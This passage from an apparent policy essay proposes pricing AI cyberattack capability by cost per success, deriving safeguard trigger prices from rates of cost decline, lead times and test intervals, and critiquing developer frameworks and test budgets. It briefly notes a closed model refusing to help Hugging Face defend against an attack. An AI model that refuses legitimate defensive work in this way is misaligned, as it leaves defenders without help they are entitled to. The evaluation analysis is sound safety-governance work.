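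Google and Anthropic also tie their assessments to increases in model capability. Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, and again if a later version is materially better. Anthropic publishes an extra risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the analysis doesn't have to cover cyber. The price of an attack, however, falls mostly because small, cheap models reach a level that expensive ones reached earlier. Such a model may trigger neither company's rules. Google's framework allows, but doesn't require, checks on models behind the frontier.

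### Measuring how much cost a model removes

Researchers at Google DeepMind had already proposed judging models by cost. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is a sharp fall in the cost of attack stages that used to be slow, expensive or too difficult for most attackers.

Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to measuring inflation. A statistics office tracks the price of a representative basket of goods, and they want to track the cost of a representative basket of attacks. They used more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat analysts, to choose seven typical sequences of stages. For each stage, they considered how much time, labour and specialist knowledge a human attacker needs, and how hard the stage is to repeat at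 scale. Tests then concentrate on the bottlenecks, the stages that hold attackers up most, to find out how much a model lowers that cost.

An invented example shows why bottlenecks matter. Suppose the three stages of an attack cost $5,000, $1,000 and $500 in labour. A model that makes the first stage ten times cheaper cuts the total from $6,500 to $2,000, but one that does the same for the last stage cuts it only to $6,050. The two models could get the same score on a test that counts solved exercises.

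Rodriguez and colleagues built 50 new exercises and tested an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on them. It solved 12, but none of the 12 hard ones, and succeeded in 209 of 1,270 runs. They concluded that the model couldn't carry out a full attack or help much with a serious one. That model is long out of date, and the headline results are success rates. To turn them into costs, a tester would also need to know what the runs cost and the price of the labour they replace.

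The proposal also measures a relative change, while a trigger has to be set in dollars. It can still help set one, because its bottleneck analysis identifies which tasks are worth pricing. Knowing the cost per success of a stage that was never an obstacle would be of little use. Google's own framework, revised a year after the proposal, still doesn't use cost in its cyber level.

### Working out the trigger price

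Suppose harm becomes likely once the cost per success falls to *P*. Safeguards take *L* years to prepare, and testers measure the cost every *E* years. If the cost falls by a factor of *f* each year, preparation has to begin by the time the cost falls to *P* × *f*^L.

The tests add a delay. In the worst case, the cost is just above the trigger on the day of one test, so nobody acts until the next, *E* years later. By then it has fallen by another factor of *f*^E. The trigger must be higher by that factor:

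trigger = P × f^(L + E)

If the harm price is $10, the lead time is one year and tests run every three months, the exponent is 1.25. The trigger is then about $75 if costs fall 5x a year, $250 if they fall 13x and $1,330 if they fall 50x. Longer lead times or test intervals raise the trigger quickly.

| Lead time | Test interval | Trigger at 5x | Trigger at 13x | Trigger at 50x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
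| 3 months | 3 months | $22 | $36 | $71 |
| 1 year | 3 months | $75 | $250 | $1,330 |
| 1 year | 6 months | $112 | $470 | $3,540 |
| 2 years | 3 months | $374 | $3,210 | $66,500 |

As in the projections, the measured cost has to be the lowest across all models and budgets.

Several attacks already cost less than some of these triggers. In May 2026, completing AISI's simulated network "The Last Ones" cost at most about $710 per success, which is below the 50x trigger in the one-year, three-month row. Epoch AI's Firefox exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, are also below that trigger. Breaking into Zero Energy cost about $50, which is below all three triggers in that row.

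The $10 harm price is an assumption, and the triggers rise in proportion to it. The criminal who attacked online shops in autumn 2026 paid about $50 per break-in. A harm price of $50 raises the triggers to about $370, $1,230 and $6,650, which puts the Firefox exploits below the 13x trigger as well.

The lead time depends on who is preparing. A developer has to build and test ways of blocking misuse and monitoring use, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes as separate layers of defence. That may take months. Everyone else has to fix their systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* points to insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance as problems that have lasted for decades, so a year won't be enough to solve them. A government preparing hospitals and small businesses might therefore need to set its threshold at a much higher cost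 than a developer would, even if both use the same measurements.

Recent warnings have come far less than a year in advance. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had presumably begun work on safeguards well before August, but anyone who relied on the public warning had only 25 days' notice.

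### Tests must be able to spend the trigger price

A $250 trigger won't work as intended if testers give up after spending $20. They would record an attack costing between $20 and $250 as impossible, even though it is already cheap enough to require action.

Even spending $250 isn't enough. If each attempt is cheap and independent, the chance of seeing no success at all is roughly:

chance of missing it = e^(−money spent ÷ true cost per success)

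A tester who spends $250 on an attack that costs $250 per success on average will miss it 37% of the time. Spending three times as much reduces that to 5%. To be reasonably sure that an attack costs more than the trigger, a tester therefore has to spend about $225, $750 or $4,000 without a success, depending on the assumed rate. Testing a suite the size of AISI's 96 narrow tasks would cost at most about $22,000, $72,000 or $383,000 per model. The actual cost would be lower, because an early success makes most of the spending on that task unnecessary.

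Common test budgets fall well short of this. In AISI's July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models, the five capped attempts at each narrow task would cost about $11 in total at 85 cents per million tokens. Five failures would rule out only a cost per success below about $5, so they can't show that a successful attack still costs more than $75.

The money must also be spent on attempts long enough for the task. A single 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 costs more than the 5x trigger, while $750 would pay for roughly 75 runs at the average cost AISI reported for runs limited to 50 million tokens.

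Attackers will be able to afford longer runs by the time the safeguards are needed. At 85 cents per million tokens, $10 buys about 12 million today. If costs fell 13x a year entirely because of lower token prices, $10 would buy about 290 million tokens in 15 months, nearly six times AISI's 50-million-token limit. The actual number is probably lower, because part of the fall comes from better models that need fewer tokens.

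In 2024, Anthropic replaced some fixed testing rules, such as using 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities, with a requirement to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. A threshold with a one-year lead time should be based on what adversaries will be able to afford in a year. Google acknowledges that outsiders may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing them, and treats this as a reason to be conservative.

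Better methods could reduce the cost of testing. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model is still solving harder tasks as its budget grows. It is also trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. If those predictions proved reliable, testers could reserve the full budget for tasks near the trigger.

### What false alarms cost

An early trigger means paying for safeguards before they are needed, and sometimes for ones that are never needed. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Safeguards also block some legitimate users, as Hugging Face found when a closed model refused to help it during an attack.

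The computing cost of monitoring looks manageable because prices are falling so fast. If monitoring makes each run 20% more expensive, a 13x annual price decline offsets the increase in 26 days, and a 5x decline offsets it in about six weeks. The harm to defenders whose requests are refused is harder to dismiss, because cheaper tokens don't help them.

Frequent testing also has drawbacks. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late, and that the company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Under the formula, moving from three months to six raises the 13x trigger from $250 to about $470, so a company can test half as often if it is willing to act earlier.

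How early to act depends on how bad it is to be late. Let *c* be the cost of having safeguards ready one month too soon, and *h* the cost of having them one month too late. On average, the cheapest policy accepts this chance of being late:

acceptable chance of being late = c ÷ (c + h)

If a month without needed safeguards does ten times as much damage as a month of unnecessary ones, the acceptable chance of safeguards arriving late is 1 in 11, or about 9%. The trigger should then be based on a rate of cost decline that has only a 9% chance of being too slow. Using a best guess at the rate would make the safeguards late about half the time.

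Developers can phase in precautions as costs fall. The Forum notes that several companies have tiered thresholds that start some precautions well before the risk becomes intolerable. Crossing the first threshold could require a developer only to run a larger test and draw up a plan, which costs little if the alarm is false. Expensive monitoring and access controls could wait until the price falls to a second, lower threshold.

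In 2025, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next leading model before it had established that they were necessary. It wanted them ready in advance and expected to need practice refining them. This is a precedent for acting on hacking before the evidence is complete, but the case is somewhat weaker for hacking because Anthropic's main concern was biological and chemical weapons, where a mistake could do much more harm than most cyberattacks.

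### The rate is uncertain

The trigger for a 50x annual cost decline is nearly 18 times the trigger for a 5x decline, so someone could reasonably object that the formula's range of answers is too wide to guide anyone.

The error looks less severe when expressed as time. The next table shows the shortest warning, in months, that each trigger would give at different true rates. It assumes a $10 harm price and tests every three months. The goal is 12 months of warning.

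| Trigger | Costs fall 5x a year | 13x a year | 50x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| $250 | 21 | 12 | 7 |
| $1,330 | 33 | 20 | 12 |

A $250 trigger leaves seven months to prepare safeguards if costs fall at the fastest of these rates, and means they are ready nine months early at the slowest. Neither outcome is disastrous for a developer that can speed up its preparations. The $75 trigger leaves only three months in the worst case, so it is a poor choice unless there are good reasons to rule out the faster rates.

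Anthropic's experience is a better argument against numerical margins. Its original policy called for tests to leave a 6x buffer, meaning a model could be scaled up sixfold before it reached a dangerous level. In one area, the company's tests were not designed to establish that buffer, and Anthropic admitted that its techniques couldn't make such predictions confidently. It dropped the number in 2024 but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

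A price margin is easier to check than that buffer, because testers can repeat the measurement every quarter and see whether the forecast held, without knowing how a developer plans to scale its next model. But the forecast is still about models that nobody has built yet, so it shares some of the buffer's weakness. If the measured cost keeps falling faster than *f*, the only safe response is to raise the trigger.

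### When price isn't the obstacle

A price trigger does little against attackers who can already pay, such as a state agency that wants to get into one power company. The Forum observes that frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally contain little about highly skilled, well-resourced groups, though these may be able to do the most harm. It also leaves open how to treat help that is small for each attacker but large across all of them. A price trigger is most useful against this kind of harm.

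Costs outside the model bill change the trigger too. If they come to *N* dollars and don't get cheaper, the trigger for the total cost becomes:

trigger = N + (P − N) × f^(L + E)

With a harm price of $10 and fixed costs of $6, the 13x trigger drops from about $250 to $105. If the fixed costs alone exceed $10, the cost of the attack never falls to the harm price, and a trigger based on the model bill would give a false alarm. But if agents take over the human work, as they did in RAND's exercises, testers who relied on the lower trigger would lose much of their warning time.

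A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, gives a different reason to be relaxed, arguing that people would probably notice small-scale cyber misuse before large-scale misuse, and that a developer can withdraw a model it serves itself. This is fair for closed models and supports good monitoring after release, but it doesn't work for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. Noticing misuse can also depend on luck, as it did when a researcher came across the exposed tools behind the autumn 2026 campaign.

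The post also criticises OpenAI's High threshold for requiring a model to automate attacks, since AI could make human hackers much more capable before it can automate attacks itself. The same criticism applies to measuring cost per success on agents working alone, which would miss a model that was most useful as an assistant.

### Capabilities that arrive already cheap

The rule works only if someone measures the cost while it is still above the trigger. For Zero Energy, the first known cost was already below the 5x trigger.

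Success rates can jump between tests even on easier exercises. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). If attempts cost the same, the cost per success fell by a factor of 2.8 in three months, compared with 1.9 under a 13x annual decline.

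The margin between the $250 trigger and $10 can absorb some of the fall in cost between tests. If the cost is just above $250 at one test and falls tenfold before the next, it will be about $25. At 13x a year, it would then take about four more months to reach $10. A 25-fold fall would bring the cost to about $10 by the next test, leaving no warning time.

OpenAI responded by no longer waiting for a warning. In December 2025, it said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. The following August, it acted because it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, before it had shown that the model was. In both cases, OpenAI assumed a model could be dangerous until shown otherwise, which doesn't require data on how prices have changed over time. But safety gets harder to show as models improve, so this standard eventually requires safeguards on almost every release.

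A model's partial progress through a simulated network is also a good reason to run a bigger test on its successor.

### Three ways to set the threshold

Falling prices don't make a fixed dollar threshold obsolete, because the trigger is a cost in current dollars and more attacks drop below it every year. If the harm price, lead time, test interval and rate all stayed the same, $250 would be as good a trigger in 2030 as it is now. A fixed token cap in the tests does go out of date, since the same money buys more tokens each year.

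The rate won't stay the same, however. If attacks follow Roodman and Bye's curve for new capabilities, and costs keep falling 4.7x a year after the second year, the trigger should depend on how long ago a model first managed the attack. For a $10 harm price, one year's lead time and quarterly tests, it would be:

| Time since first success | Trigger |
|---|---|
| None | About $750 |
| One year | About $140 |
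| Two years | About $70 |

A single threshold of $250 would leave too little time to prepare for new attacks and raise the alarm too early for old ones. By revising the threshold every year, a developer or regulator could account for this difference and for new evidence about what attackers pay and how long safeguards take. However, a company under commercial pressure could use a yearly revision to lower its threshold. Publishing the inputs would make this easier to spot, because outsiders could recalculate the threshold.

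A capability threshold that ignores cost doesn't depend on a forecast of how fast costs will fall. It takes effect the first time a model succeeds, whatever the price. If an attack starts at $100,000 per success and its cost falls 13x a year, this threshold takes effect about three and a half years before the cost reaches $10. A $250 threshold would take effect more than two years later. Safeguards during those two years would be largely wasted if the attack is only worth making thousands of times over. But if a single attack could shut down a hospital network, some people who might want to do that can already afford $100,000.

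Even this kind of threshold implicitly depends on the tester's budget. AISI warns that small budgets can make a model look further from a dangerous threshold than it is. A company that sets a capability threshold without specifying a test budget leaves the choice of budget, the most important number, to whoever runs the test.

It therefore makes sense to use the capability threshold first, with a large published budget, and to start measuring price after any success. For attacks that do most of their harm through large numbers, the developer can then hold back the more expensive safeguards until the cost of an attack falls to a trigger that the developer revises every year. For attacks where one success would be a disaster, the first success in testing should trigger those safeguards, even if it cost $100,000.
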